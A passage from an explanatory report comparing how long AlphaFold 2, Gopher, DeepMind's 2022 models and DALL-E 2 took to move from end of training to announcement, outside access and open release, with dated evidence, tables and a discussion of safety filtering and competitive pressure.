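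In August 2020, the contest's organisers and assessors met online and discussed the astonishing predictions of an anonymous entrant, group 427. They did not know it was AlphaFold 2. One assessor said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and his colleagues could test this with a protein from a heat-loving microbe, because nobody knew its structure and so the answer could not have leaked. They had X-ray measurements of the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, because they lacked a good enough starting model. CASP added the protein to the contest, and Lupas's team solved the structure easily using group 427's prediction. The other teams' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to be of use.

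So a small group of experts knew, more than three months before the announcement, that someone had built such a system, and one laboratory had already benefited from it.

### The complaint about a result without a method

On 30 November, DeepMind said it was preparing a paper and looking for ways to give more people access. In the meantime it would work with a few specialist groups on specific diseases. It explained the main ideas behind AlphaFold 2's design in a conference talk and a short summary, but did not give enough detail to rebuild the system.

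Many scientists objected that DeepMind had announced the solution to a famous problem without giving them anything they could use. Lupas and colleagues praised the result highly, but when their article appeared on 24 May 2021, almost six months after the announcement, they could still describe the method only "to the extent revealed". They had to rely on the talk and on other experts' interpretations of it.

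The complaint gave little reason to distrust AlphaFold 2's results, because CASP had tested it on proteins whose structures DeepMind could not have known, a stricter check than most published papers receive. It had more force as a complaint about usefulness, since a high contest score does not help a biologist who needs the shape of one particular protein. DeepMind had also built AlphaFold on decades of publicly funded work. Almost every structure it learned from came from a free public archive, and Lupas and colleagues put the public investment behind such data at many billions of dollars.

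DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in the "human" category, in which a team submits its own predictions. CASP also accepts entries from automated servers and publishes their predictions soon after each deadline, while the contest is still running. For the protein that Lupas's group had supplied, 11 teams submitted the prediction of a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, a few with small changes. If DeepMind had entered AlphaFold 2 as a public server, other scientists could have used it in the summer of 2020.

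### RoseTTAFold

David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, long one of the strongest in the field, used the ideas DeepMind had outlined to build its own system, RoseTTAFold, before DeepMind published its paper. The laboratory posted a preprint in mid-June 2021, about 28 weeks after the announcement. RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much better than earlier programs, and biologists could submit their own proteins to it through a website. *Science* published the reviewed paper on 15 July, the same day *Nature* published DeepMind's.

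The coincidence led people to suspect that RoseTTAFold had forced DeepMind to act. Three days after the preprint, on 18 June, Hassabis wrote on Twitter that the AlphaFold 2 paper was under review and that open-source code and broad free access would come with it. In November DeepMind had promised a paper but had not committed to releasing the code. *Nature* also handled the manuscript faster than the first AlphaFold paper. According to the dates usually given, it received the manuscript on 11 May, accepted it on 12 July and published it on 15 July, a total of 65 days compared with 288 for AlphaFold 1.

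If those dates are right, however, DeepMind had submitted the paper about five weeks before the RoseTTAFold preprint appeared. On 22 July 2021 DeepMind also published predictions for hundreds of thousands of proteins, together with a second *Nature* paper, written with the European Bioinformatics Institute, a public data centre near Cambridge. It could hardly have started that work as late as June. RoseTTAFold could have shortened the journal's process by a few weeks at most. It may have had more influence on what DeepMind released, since partial code like that of 2020 would have compared badly with a free rival. But no public document shows that DeepMind changed its plans, and DeepMind could have heard about Baker's progress before June.

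Most of the 227 days between the announcement and the release passed before *Nature* received the manuscript. DeepMind used some of that time to make AlphaFold 2 easier for others to run. In the contest, the program had repeated much of its calculation for each protein with different random choices. The team found that this hardly improved the predictions, and removing it made the network eight times faster. The team also fine-tuned the models again and tested them on more than 10,000 recent structures, using a copy of the public archive downloaded on 15 February 2021. So at least some of the work described in the paper took place more than two months after the announcement. It is unclear from the sources how much of the remaining time DeepMind needed and how much it spent deciding what to share.

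### Open code and a public database

On 15 July 2021 DeepMind released working code and weights along with the paper. It had trained five models for the contest and later fine-tuned them to also estimate how accurate the overall predicted shape was. The download instructions list both sets, so outsiders received both. The table gives the lag to open access for the contest models. The lag for the fine-tuned models was shorter, at most 328 days.

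| | AlphaFold 1 | AlphaFold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contest began | 1 May 2018 | 18 May 2020 |
| Regular season ended | 31 July 2018 | 21 August 2020 |
| Results announced | Start of December 2018 | 30 November 2020 |
| Paper and code published | 15 January 2020 | 15 July 2021 |
| Proteins the code could predict | Those in the 2018 contest | Any single protein, within the computer's memory limits |
| Lag to announcement | At least 4 months | 101–196 days |
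| Lag to open access | No full release | 328–423 days |

There is no good evidence that outsiders ran AlphaFold 2 before 15 July, so selected users and the general public got access on the same day. The licence for the weights did not allow commercial use at first, but DeepMind lifted that restriction in January 2022.

Running the program took some skill and equipment. The network could predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids in about a minute on one GPU, but the user also had to search enormous databases for related sequences. Independent programmers soon made this easier with ColabFold, which searches faster and runs on Google computers that people can use free through a web page.

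DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put finished predictions in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database, so most biologists did not need to run the model themselves. The database opened on 22 July 2021 with about 365,000 structures, covering nearly all human proteins and those of 20 other organisms. Until then, decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021). The database grew to almost a million structures by May 2022. On 28 July 2022 DeepMind expanded it to around 200 million, nearly every known protein.

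People with the program could also study questions that the database did not cover. The database then held only single proteins, but many proteins work in groups. *Where to From Here?* describes a study in which Baker's laboratory and another combined RoseTTAFold with AlphaFold to look for proteins that fit together. Starting from 8.3 million pairs in yeast, they found 106 assemblies that nobody had identified before.

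DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in a *Nature* paper on 8 May 2024. The model also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and other molecules. At first outsiders could use it only through a website for non-commercial research. The code followed in November, six months after the paper. The licence still rules out commercial use, but companies can use AlphaFold 2 or open equivalents of AlphaFold 3, such as Boltz-2.

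## Gopher, 2020 to 2022: a year between training and paper

When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2 on 30 November 2020, it was also training Gopher, a language model that outperformed GPT-3 on most tests. Training ended between 9 and 31 December. DeepMind announced Gopher about a year later, on 8 December 2021, and has never let outsiders run it. DeepMind had no contest to enter with Gopher and was not preparing to sell access to it, so no outside event determined the announcement date.

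### How Gopher compared with GPT-3

Gopher predicts the next piece of a text, as GPT-2 and GPT-3 do. It has 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3. DeepMind trained it on web pages, books, news articles and computer code. This collection was 10.5 terabytes, according to *large language models shrink*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which DeepMind announced Gopher, compares it with the best earlier language models on 124 tasks. Gopher did better on 100 of them. The table shows four of the comparisons with GPT-3.

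| Test | GPT-3 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, middle-school exams | 58.1% | 75.1% |
| Reading comprehension, high-school exams | 46.8% | 71.6% |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 43.9% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA, general-knowledge questions | 71.2% | 57.1% |

MMLU questions have four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%, while human experts would score about 90%. Gopher improved most on reading and on subjects that depend on knowing facts. It scored 23.7% in high-school mathematics, no better than guessing.

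The MMLU score may be slightly too high because Gopher could have seen some of the questions in training. MMLU had been public since September 2020, and DeepMind collected the web pages for Gopher's training data that November. DeepMind removed training documents that resembled some of its other tests, but not MMLU, which it mistakenly described as newer than the training data. This would not affect the general result, because Gopher also did better than GPT-3 at predicting text in 16 of 18 varied collections.

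Gopher could also hold a conversation if the prompt described a polite, knowledgeable assistant. It gave some useful answers about cell biology, but in another conversation it said that no country in South America speaks French and that $e^{i\pi}+1$ is 2 (it is 0). When the user asked if it was uncertain about any of its answers, it said no.

### When training ended

The best evidence for when training ended is in an appendix on carbon emissions. Rae and colleagues reported there that they trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, at a Google data centre in Georgia. The run took just over 38 days, so it ended between 9 December, if it began on 1 November, and 31 December. The announcement came 342 to 364 days later.

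The emissions figure also confirms what the 920 hours refer to. Gopher trained on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips, each drawing an estimated 283 watts. The data centre used another 8% for cooling and other overheads, and each megawatt-hour produced 0.33 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

$$4096 \times 0.000283\ \text{MW} \times 920\ \text{h} \times 1.08 \times 0.33\ \text{t/MWh} \approx 380\ \text{t}$$

This matches the paper's total, so the whole set of chips ran for 920 hours. Any interruptions would have made the run end later in December, but still within the range.

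Gopher's model card also gives December 2020 as the "model date". That entry was unreliable on GPT-2's card, but here it matches the appendix, and DeepMind had little reason to misstate the months in an estimate of emissions. The date of the web pages suggests the later part of the range, since DeepMind had to collect and filter them in November before training on them.

DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, as AIwire's *DeepMind Experimenting with Its Nascent Gopher 280 Billion Parameter Language Model* reported that month.

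It is less clear when DeepMind staff outside the team began using Gopher. The model card lists DeepMind researchers as the intended users, and the paper credits eight people with "model serving" (making a trained model available for others to query). Neither document gives a date.

### What outsiders did not know during 2021

DeepMind finished Gopher 195 to 217 days after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper. Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities therefore lists seven months as the time taken to produce a better model than GPT-3. But the first comparable model the public heard of was Naver's, a year after GPT-3, so anyone relying on public information in the summer of 2021 would have thought OpenAI's lead had lasted a year.

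The best public models also gave a poor idea of what was possible. In October 2021, about ten months after Gopher was trained, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Megatron-Turing NLG. It has 530 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as Gopher. It was slightly better than Gopher on three tests of common sense but scored only 47.9% on the high-school reading test, almost 24 points lower.

In September 2021, 73 people on the forecasting site Hypermind predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score by any AI system would be 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. A straight line between those points reaches 60% around the end of 2022, but DeepMind had finished training Gopher, which scored 60%, two years earlier. The forecasters had no way to find out Gopher's score, and DeepMind's own staff may not have known it for much of that time, because DeepMind may not have run the test until well into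 2021.

### Why the paper took a year

Cottier estimated that the Gopher paper could have come out nine months sooner if DeepMind had started work on it as soon as training ended and published it when it was ready. As with GPT-3, he allowed about three months for tests and writing. With the dates above, the avoidable delay was eight to nine months, or seven to eight if the work took four months, as it later did for Meta's OPT-175B.

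Three months does seem short for this paper. DeepMind tested Gopher on 152 tasks, trained smaller versions for comparison, and studied how to train and run such models with less computation. The slow part was designing the tests and interpreting the results, which took dozens of researchers. Computing time was not the obstacle, because testing Gopher took less than 1% as many operations as training it.

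Some of that work took place very late. In one of the printed conversations, Gopher was asked who won the women's US Open tennis championship in 2021 and named Naomi Osaka, the 2020 winner. The 2021 final was on 11 September, so the team was presumably still experimenting with the model more than eight months after training ended. The paper also compares Gopher with Megatron-Turing NLG, which was not public until October.

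DeepMind therefore could not have published this exact paper in the spring of 2021, although it could have published a shorter one. The late additions are only weak evidence that the team needed the whole year. Researchers in no hurry to publish will add newer comparisons, so the additions may have resulted from the delay rather than caused it.

DeepMind spent part of the year studying harm. The team found that larger models responded to toxic prompts with more toxic text, that Gopher associated jobs such as carpenter and receptionist with the gender stereotypically linked to them, and that it was worse at predicting African American English. In related work, DeepMind used Gopher to generate questions that provoked its conversational version into insulting the user and repeating discriminatory jokes. But Rae and colleagues did not write that they had held the paper back until these studies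 were done.

DeepMind released the Gopher paper with two others. One surveyed the ethical and social risks of language models. The other introduced RETRO, a model that looks up relevant passages in its training text while it writes. With 7 billion parameters, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3 and took less than a tenth of the computing to train. The joint release suggests that DeepMind coordinated the three papers, and the Gopher paper could have been ready before the others, but no public statement confirms either point.

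Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld Gopher's weights, training code and data to limit the spread of things that could do harm unless more work was done to make them behave as people intend. This is some direct evidence of caution about spreading the technology, but it concerns a different decision from the paper's delay. Cottier guessed that DeepMind had delayed the paper for the same reason, and his summary for Rethink Priorities says the delay was apparently motivated in part by a wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

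Because DeepMind had no plan to offer access to Gopher, delaying the paper could only slow down developers who wanted to build their own models. The paper contained useful advice for them. For example, DeepMind had stored Gopher's weights in a compact number format and later discovered that many had stopped changing during training because each adjustment was too small to register. Keeping a more precise copy of the weights solved the problem. Cottier thought the delay probably slowed other developers significantly, though he did not estimate by how much. But several of them had announced models of GPT-3's size without DeepMind's advice by the time the paper came out.

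Peer review accounts for much of the wait for AlphaGo and AlphaFold, but it did not delay Gopher, because DeepMind posted the paper as a preprint. The strongest evidence is for ordinary research and writing, which took at least some of the year. Deliberate caution is a plausible reason for the rest, but the case for it assumes that Irving's remark about the weights also applies to the paper.

### No date by which to disclose

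OpenAI had to disclose GPT-3 to offer it to customers. DeepMind had no customers for Gopher, and as part of Google it did not need sales or publicity to pay for its next model. If DeepMind had waited another six months to publish the paper, nobody outside the company could have known about the delay.

Outsiders could measure the lag only after DeepMind chose to publish the training dates. Without the emissions estimate and the model card, their best clue would have been the web pages from November 2020, which would have shown only that the lag was between 0 and 402 days. If DeepMind had never published the paper, a study like Cottier's would not include the model. Lists of release lags omit models that developers train and never mention, so these lists can make developers look quicker to disclose than they are.

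DeepMind wrote in Gopher's model card, "We will not make this model available publicly", and nearly six years after training ended, it still has not released the model to the public.

### DeepMind's models of 2022

DeepMind announced five more well-known models before ChatGPT appeared. It published a detailed paper on each but did not release the weights or offer an API.

| Model | Announced in 2022 | What it does |
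|---|---|---|
| AlphaCode | February | Writes programs to solve problems from coding contests |
| Chinchilla | March | Writes text, like Gopher |
| Flamingo | April | Answers questions about pictures and videos |
| Gato | May | Plays video games, chats and controls a robot arm with a single network |
| Sparrow | September | Holds conversations and looks up evidence on the web |

Outsiders received slightly more with AlphaCode, because DeepMind also published the programming problems it had used for training and testing.

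None of the five papers dates the end of training as precisely as Gopher's does. AlphaCode learned from program code that DeepMind collected in July 2021, so less than seven months passed between the end of its training and its announcement. DeepMind built Flamingo by adding parts that process images to a finished copy of Chinchilla, and announced the two models only a month apart. Training the new parts, testing the result and writing a long paper probably took more than a month, so DeepMind must have been using Chinchilla for some time before announcing it. There is no comparable evidence for Gato.

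Chinchilla also showed that Gopher had used computing inefficiently. Rae and colleagues had noticed that Gopher predicted text less well than the trend from their smaller models suggested, and thought it might need more training. Chinchilla used about as much computing as Gopher, but had a quarter of the parameters and learned from more than four times as much text. It scored about 67.5% on MMLU, already above the forecasters' average for June 2023. DeepMind had held Gopher back for a year, and less than four months after announcing it, published a better model that also needed less computing to run.

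Sparrow was the closest of the five to a consumer product. DeepMind started with Chinchilla and used people's ratings of its answers to make it more helpful and less likely to break a set of rules, much as OpenAI did for ChatGPT. Paid participants talked to Sparrow as part of a study to train and test it, but could not use it for their own purposes. DeepMind presented Sparrow as a research model about ten weeks before OpenAI opened ChatGPT to everyone. In January 2023 Hassabis said DeepMind was considering a limited public test of Sparrow that year. Google instead released Bard, a chatbot based on a different model, in March.

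## DALL-E 2, 2021 to 2022: from invited testers to anyone in six months

Training of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, probably ended between December 2021 and the system's announcement on 6 April 2022. OpenAI gave about 200 outsiders access on the day of the announcement, then let in more people by invitation. On 28 September, 175 days after the announcement, it opened the service to anyone who signed up. GPT-3 had taken 539 days to reach that stage, and DeepMind never let outsiders use Gopher. OpenAI said better safeguards had allowed it to widen access, but two rivals had made their own image generators available that summer.

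### How DALL-E 2 makes a picture

DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture or a caption into a list of about a thousand numbers, called an embedding. CLIP was trained to place each picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Pictures and text therefore share one representation, which records a picture's content and style.

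The other main component is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to a picture in many small steps. The network $\epsilon_\theta$ sees the noisy picture $x_t$ and the step number $t$, and guesses what noise the program added. Training reduces the average error

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t) \rVert^2\right]$$

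To make a new picture, the network starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, explain how OpenAI combined the two. A network called the prior takes a caption $y$ and produces a suitable picture embedding $z$. A diffusion model called the decoder then produces a picture $x$ to fit the embedding. Since each picture has only one embedding, the probability of a picture given a caption is the product of the two stages:

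$$P(x \mid y) = P(x \mid z, y)\,P(z \mid y)$$

The decoder's picture is only 64 pixels wide, and two more diffusion models enlarge it to 256 and then 1,024 pixels. Users can skip the caption and start from the embedding of an existing picture, which gives variations with the same subject and style but different details. The embedding records poorly which property belongs to which object, so DALL-E 2 often confused the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue one. It was also bad at spelling words in its pictures.

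### The first DALL-E and GLIDE

OpenAI announced the first DALL-E in January 2021. It generated a picture piece by piece, much as GPT-3 generates text, and its pictures were 256 by 256 pixels, according to Platformer's *How DALL-E could power a creative revolution*. OpenAI published CLIP but never released the full DALL-E.

In December 2021 OpenAI announced a better system, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, in *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). Judges preferred its pictures to the first DALL-E's 87% of the time for realism and 69% of the time for matching the caption. DALL-E had an advantage because CLIP had picked the best of its many attempts at each caption.

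OpenAI kept the full GLIDE private because it would have let unskilled people make convincing fakes. It published the weights of a separate 300-million-parameter model, after removing pictures of people, violent objects and some hate symbols from the training data. Testers could not get this model to produce recognisable people. It was also worse at harmless tasks that combined unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. OpenAI had followed the small GPT-2 with larger versions, but it never published the full GLIDE.

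GLIDE shows that OpenAI had much of DALL-E 2's ability months before the announcement. Ramesh and colleagues asked judges to compare the two, and the judges chose DALL-E 2 48.9% of the time for realism, 45.3% for matching the caption and 70.5% for variety. The version of DALL-E 2 in their paper therefore made more varied pictures than GLIDE, and pictures four times as wide, but not more realistic ones. The public could not use an OpenAI image generator of this quality until 28 September 2022, at least 271 days after the GLIDE paper.

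### When training ended

OpenAI trained two versions of DALL-E 2 and has not said when it finished either. Most of the experiments in the paper used a research version. OpenAI trained the other, a "production version", for longer and on a larger collection of pictures that it had filtered for safety and quality. This was presumably the version that outsiders began using on 6 April 2022, so its training had ended by then.

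Outside testing suggests a slightly earlier date. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers in February to "red team" DALL-E 2, or deliberately look for its flaws. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) confirms that outside experts tested the model in early 2022. If the testers had the finished version, training ended by 28 February, at least 37 days before the announcement. But the testing was meant to improve the system, so OpenAI may have trained it further afterwards.

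The early end of the range is poorly supported. Ramesh and colleagues credit part of their method for training the enlarging models to a paper that Rombach and colleagues posted in December 2021. If OpenAI learned of the method from that paper, it was still training the research version on or after 1 December. But OpenAI could have heard of the method sooner, and the production version had a somewhat different design.

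The amount of training is consistent with a December start. The research version's decoder had nearly the same design as GLIDE and trained for 800,000 steps, about a third of GLIDE's 2.5 million, with the same number of pictures in each step. OpenAI could plausibly have finished this training by the end of February, but it did not disclose how much longer it trained the production version.

OpenAI also published a system card about DALL-E 2's risks and limitations. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, OpenAI created the card's online folder on 30 March 2022 and last changed it on 20 July. So OpenAI was preparing to publish by late March, but it could have finished training well before that.

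Kahn (2022), in *Move over, Photoshop*, reported the announcement of DALL·E 2 in *Fortune* on 6 April. A timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) mistakenly puts the paper and the first users in March, which would make the latest possible date at least six days earlier. It also puts the beta in June, although OpenAI's own post about the beta is dated 20 July.

The best available estimate is therefore that training ended between 1 December 2021 and 6 April 2022, 0 to 126 days before the announcement. If the February testers had the finished model, the lag was at least 37 days.

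### Filtering before training

OpenAI did most of its published safety research on GPT-2 after announcing the model. For DALL-E 2, it did some of the safety work before training, so that work did not add to the time between training and release.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. Staff labelled a few hundred examples of each kind and used them to train programs that searched all the data. They set the programs to remove any doubtful picture, because a model can learn something later more easily than it can unlearn it. The programs removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed pictures were neither violent nor sexual.

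OpenAI tested the filters by training two copies of GLIDE, one on the full collection and one on what remained after filtering. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, but almost all its images for the prompt "a ceo" showed men. The filters had removed more pictures of women than of men, possibly because the collection contained more sexualised pictures of women. Filtering made the word "woman" 14% less common in the captions and "man" 6% less common.

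To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence on training. It trained another program to guess whether a picture came from the original collection or the filtered one, and gave each picture the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{original} \mid \text{picture})}{P(\text{filtered} \mid \text{picture})}$$

If the filters had often removed pictures of a certain kind, the ones that remained would look more typical of the original collection. A picture counted four times if the program gave it an 80% chance of coming from that collection. After this correction, both words were within about 1% of their original frequency. This undid the bias that the filters had added, but not any bias already in the collection.

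OpenAI also found that earlier models sometimes copied their training pictures. In a test with 50,000 captions from the training data, a few hundred of the results were copies, nearly all of simple graphics that appeared many times in slightly different forms. OpenAI removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the training pictures, and trained a new model. When it repeated the test, it found no copies, and judges slightly preferred the new model's pictures.

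### From 23 testers to three million users

The table counts from the announcement and from the estimated end of training.

| Date in 2022 | Who could use DALL-E 2 | Days after announcement | Days after end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 23 outside testers | 37–64 days before | Unknown |
| 6 April | About 200 invited outsiders | 0 | 0–126 |
| 18 May | Up to 1,000 more people each week | 42 | 42–168 |
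| 20 July | One million more people, by invitation over several weeks | 105 | 105–231 |
| 28 September | Anyone who signed up | 175 | 175–301 |
| 3 November | Developers, through an API | 211 | 211–337 |

The February testers had access to DALL-E 2 before the public knew it existed. Their main recommendation was to limit the first release to people OpenAI trusted, and Vox reports that OpenAI followed it. This is the clearest case of safety testing affecting who got access to DALL-E 2. OpenAI had let businesses use GPT-3 while researchers were still studying its biases, but it did not let the first users of DALL-E 2 use it commercially.

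OpenAI counted 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users at the start. Vox reported about 400, including OpenAI's employees and board members. Vox's report is the earliest good evidence that staff outside the team were using DALL-E 2, though they had probably started sooner.

By 18 May, these users had made more than 3 million pictures, according to Jang's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). OpenAI then began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist, which would have added about 9,000 by 20 July. That day, OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced that the company would invite a million people over the coming weeks, a far larger expansion than any before it. Beta users could make some pictures free each month, buy more at about 3 cents each, and sell what they made.

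When OpenAI removed the waitlist on 28 September, DALL-E 2 had more than 1.5 million active users, who made over 2 million pictures a day. By 3 November, when OpenAI opened the API, more than 3 million people were using it and making over 4 million pictures a day, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022). Microsoft was already building DALL-E 2 into a design program and its Bing search engine. OpenAI did not publish the weights at any stage.

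### What OpenAI changed between the steps

During the first six weeks, OpenAI improved the filters that block forbidden requests and the software that detects violations. It asked users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. Jang reported that the system had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the pictures that users downloaded or shared publicly, and that human reviewers confirmed violations in about 30% of the flagged pictures. That is at most about 1.5 confirmed violations per 10,000 pictures.

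This low rate was weak evidence that DALL-E 2 was ready for the public. OpenAI had chosen most of the users, and those users knew they could lose their accounts for a violation. The rate also excludes any harmful pictures the software missed.

Before the July beta, OpenAI began rejecting uploaded images that contained realistic faces and requests for images of public figures, including celebrities and politicians. It also took steps to stop DALL-E 2 from producing realistic faces of actual people. These limits addressed the main fear about GLIDE, that people would use it to make convincing fakes, without removing all images of people from the training data.

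OpenAI also tried to reduce bias. Its system card had included pictures of lawyers and flight attendants that showed racial and gender stereotypes. OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a change for requests such as "firefighter" that describe a person without specifying race or gender. In an internal test of the change, users were 12 times as likely after it to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI did not give the percentages, but a twelvefold increase means that at most about 8% had said so before. The test did not measure whether the pictures reflected the world's population more accurately, which was OpenAI's stated aim.

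OpenAI made this change in the system around the model, so it did not need to retrain DALL-E 2. Filters that check requests and uploads did not require retraining either. OpenAI could therefore continue this work while people were using the system, so the work alone does not explain why others had to wait.

Between July and September, OpenAI made its filters harder to get around and added new ways to detect and respond to misuse. It did not publish measurements of the improvement.

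### Safeguards, servers and rivals

OpenAI said it removed the DALL-E 2 waitlist in September because of what it had learned from real use. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) reported this explanation the same day. But *OpenAI removes DALL-E waitlist, allowing anyone to sign up, and tests API* (2022) pointed out that start-ups were already offering easier access. Midjourney had opened its image generator to the public in mid-July, a few days before OpenAI's beta. Stability AI had published the weights of Stable Diffusion on 22 August, 37 days before OpenAI removed the waitlist.

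The most direct evidence that competition mattered is about the April announcement. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were eager to release DALL-E 2 because they saw that others "were catching up". Meta had posted a paper on a rival system, Make-A-Scene, in March. Make-A-Scene scored 11.84 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.87 on a standard measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones, where lower is better.

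Midjourney is a poor explanation for the July beta, because OpenAI had already planned to launch a product that summer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April that he hoped to do so. In *DALL•E 2*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was starting with a research preview to work out how to limit harm and to give people time to adapt. Midjourney could have affected the exact date of the beta or the number of invitations, but OpenAI had chosen the season more than three months earlier.

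OpenAI also had a practical reason to wait. Michigan Public (2022) reported that making pictures took so much energy that company officials feared for their servers if too many people tried at once. GLIDE took 15 seconds to make a picture on one powerful chip. At that speed, 2 million pictures a day would keep about 350 chips running constantly, and OpenAI would have needed more for the busiest hours. DALL-E 2 may have been faster or slower, but these figures suggest that serving a million people required preparation even if the safeguards were ready.

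The September opening is harder to explain, since OpenAI had not announced a date for it. It came 70 days after the beta began, whereas GPT-3 had stayed in private beta for 525 days. Pressure from Stable Diffusion could account for the difference. But OpenAI had also gained experience from GPT-3, and the waitlist no longer limited DALL-E 2 to a small, trusted group, since 1.5 million people were already using it.

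Stable Diffusion may also have weakened the safety argument for restricting access to DALL-E 2. Once people could download a similar program and run it without OpenAI's filters, keeping them off DALL-E 2 did much less to prevent fake pictures. OpenAI could then have opened the service because of a rival and still believed that doing so was safe. The dates fit this explanation, commercial pressure alone, and OpenAI's own account. To tell which explanation is right, outsiders would need to know how often the safeguards failed in July and September, and what failure rate OpenAI had decided to accept.

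The announcement may have encouraged competitors. Vox quotes a warning in the system card that demonstrating the technology could lead others to invest more in it. In June, a developer released a miniature imitation that anyone could use, according to Tech Brew's *OpenAI announced a million-person public beta for DALL-E 2* (2022). Stable Diffusion had earlier origins, in the December 2021 research by Rombach and colleagues from which OpenAI had borrowed part of its training method.

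Some people thought OpenAI had waited too long. *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) quotes a commenter who wrote on the day it opened that DALL-E had "missed the boat" after starting with no equal. Even so, OpenAI's reported number of users doubled in the next 36 days.

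## The intervals side by side, and their use as a baseline since ChatGPT

The table below compares DALL-E 2 with the earlier systems. Lags are in days from the end of training, and "never" means that outsiders still could not run the system on 5 December 2026.

| System | Training ended | Lag to announcement | Lag to first outside access | Lag to open access | Weights published | Evidence for the training date |
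|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | By 9 October 2015 | At least 110 | Never | Never | No | Strong for the latest date, none for the earliest |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 9 October 2015 – 9 March 2016 | 0–152 | Never | Never | No | Weak |
| AlphaGo Master | 15 March – 29 December 2016 | 6–295 | Never | Never | No | Weak |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | By 7 April 2017 | At least 194 | Never | Never | No | Strong for the latest date, none for the earliest |
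| AlphaFold 1 | By 31 July 2018 | At least 4 months | Never in full | Never in full | Partial release | Strong for the latest date, none for the earliest |
| GPT-2, full model | 6 November 2018 – 14 February 2019 | 0–100 | 76–180 | 264–364 | Yes | Weak: one employee's memory |
| GPT-3 | 1 October 2019 – 28 March 2020 | 61–240 | 75–254 | 600–779 | No | Fair for the earliest date, weak for the latest |
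| AlphaFold 2 | 18 May – 21 August 2020 | 101–196 | 328–423 | 328–423 | Yes | Strong: contest deadlines |
| Gopher | 9–31 December 2020 | 342–364 | Never | Never | No | Strong: emissions estimate |
| DALL-E 2 | 1 December 2021 – 6 April 2022 | 0–126 | 0–126 | 175–301 | No | Weak for the earliest date, strong for the latest |

The calculations that follow use one version of each system: the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, the full GPT-2 and the second AlphaFold.

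### Counting the systems that never opened

AlphaGo and Gopher have not yet been released for open access, so only the minimum lag is known for each. Statisticians call such measurements censored. The minimum so far is 4,075 days for AlphaGo and 2,165 days for Gopher.

| Treatment of AlphaGo and Gopher | Mean lag to open access | Median lag to open access |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 228–311 days | 220–333 days |
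| Leave them out | 342–467 days | 296–394 days |
| Count the wait so far | At least 1,268 days | 464–601 days |

The easiest mistake is to leave out the two unreleased systems, since a list of release dates doesn't include them. Omitting them cuts the mean by almost three quarters. The third row's mean is not much use either, because it depends heavily on the day of the calculation. The median is better because, with six systems, it lies halfway between the third and fourth shortest lags, so it stays the same whether DeepMind releases Gopher next year or never.

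Another way to handle the problem is to count how many systems were open a fixed time after training. After one year, anyone could use DALL-E 2, probably the full GPT-2 and possibly AlphaFold 2. AlphaGo, GPT-3 and Gopher were still closed.

### How the milestone changes the order

Whether GPT-3 or AlphaFold 2 was released faster depends on whether one counts first outside access or access for everyone. Selected outsiders could use GPT-3 at most 254 days after training, while nobody outside DeepMind could run AlphaFold 2 for at least 328 days, so OpenAI was faster to first outside access by at least 74 days. But AlphaFold 2 was open to everyone after at most 423 days and GPT-3 after at least 600, so DeepMind was faster to open access by at least 177 days. Both results hold wherever in its range each training date falls. The ranges for the time from training to announcement overlap, so it is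 unclear which was shorter.

DALL-E 2's ranking changes even more. It may have been the quickest of the six to reach open access, but OpenAI still hasn't released its weights, whereas GPT-2's were public within about a year.

The comparison between the two companies also depends on which milestone is used. OpenAI let some outsiders use each of its three systems within 254 days, while DeepMind did not do so for any of its three. Each company published weights within that time for only one system. Gopher's lag to announcement was certainly longer than those of GPT-2, GPT-3, AlphaFold 2 and DALL-E 2. Only AlphaGo's lag, whose maximum is unknown, could have been as long.

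### Whether release was slower before ChatGPT

People make this claim in both directions, and the answer depends on the milestone again.

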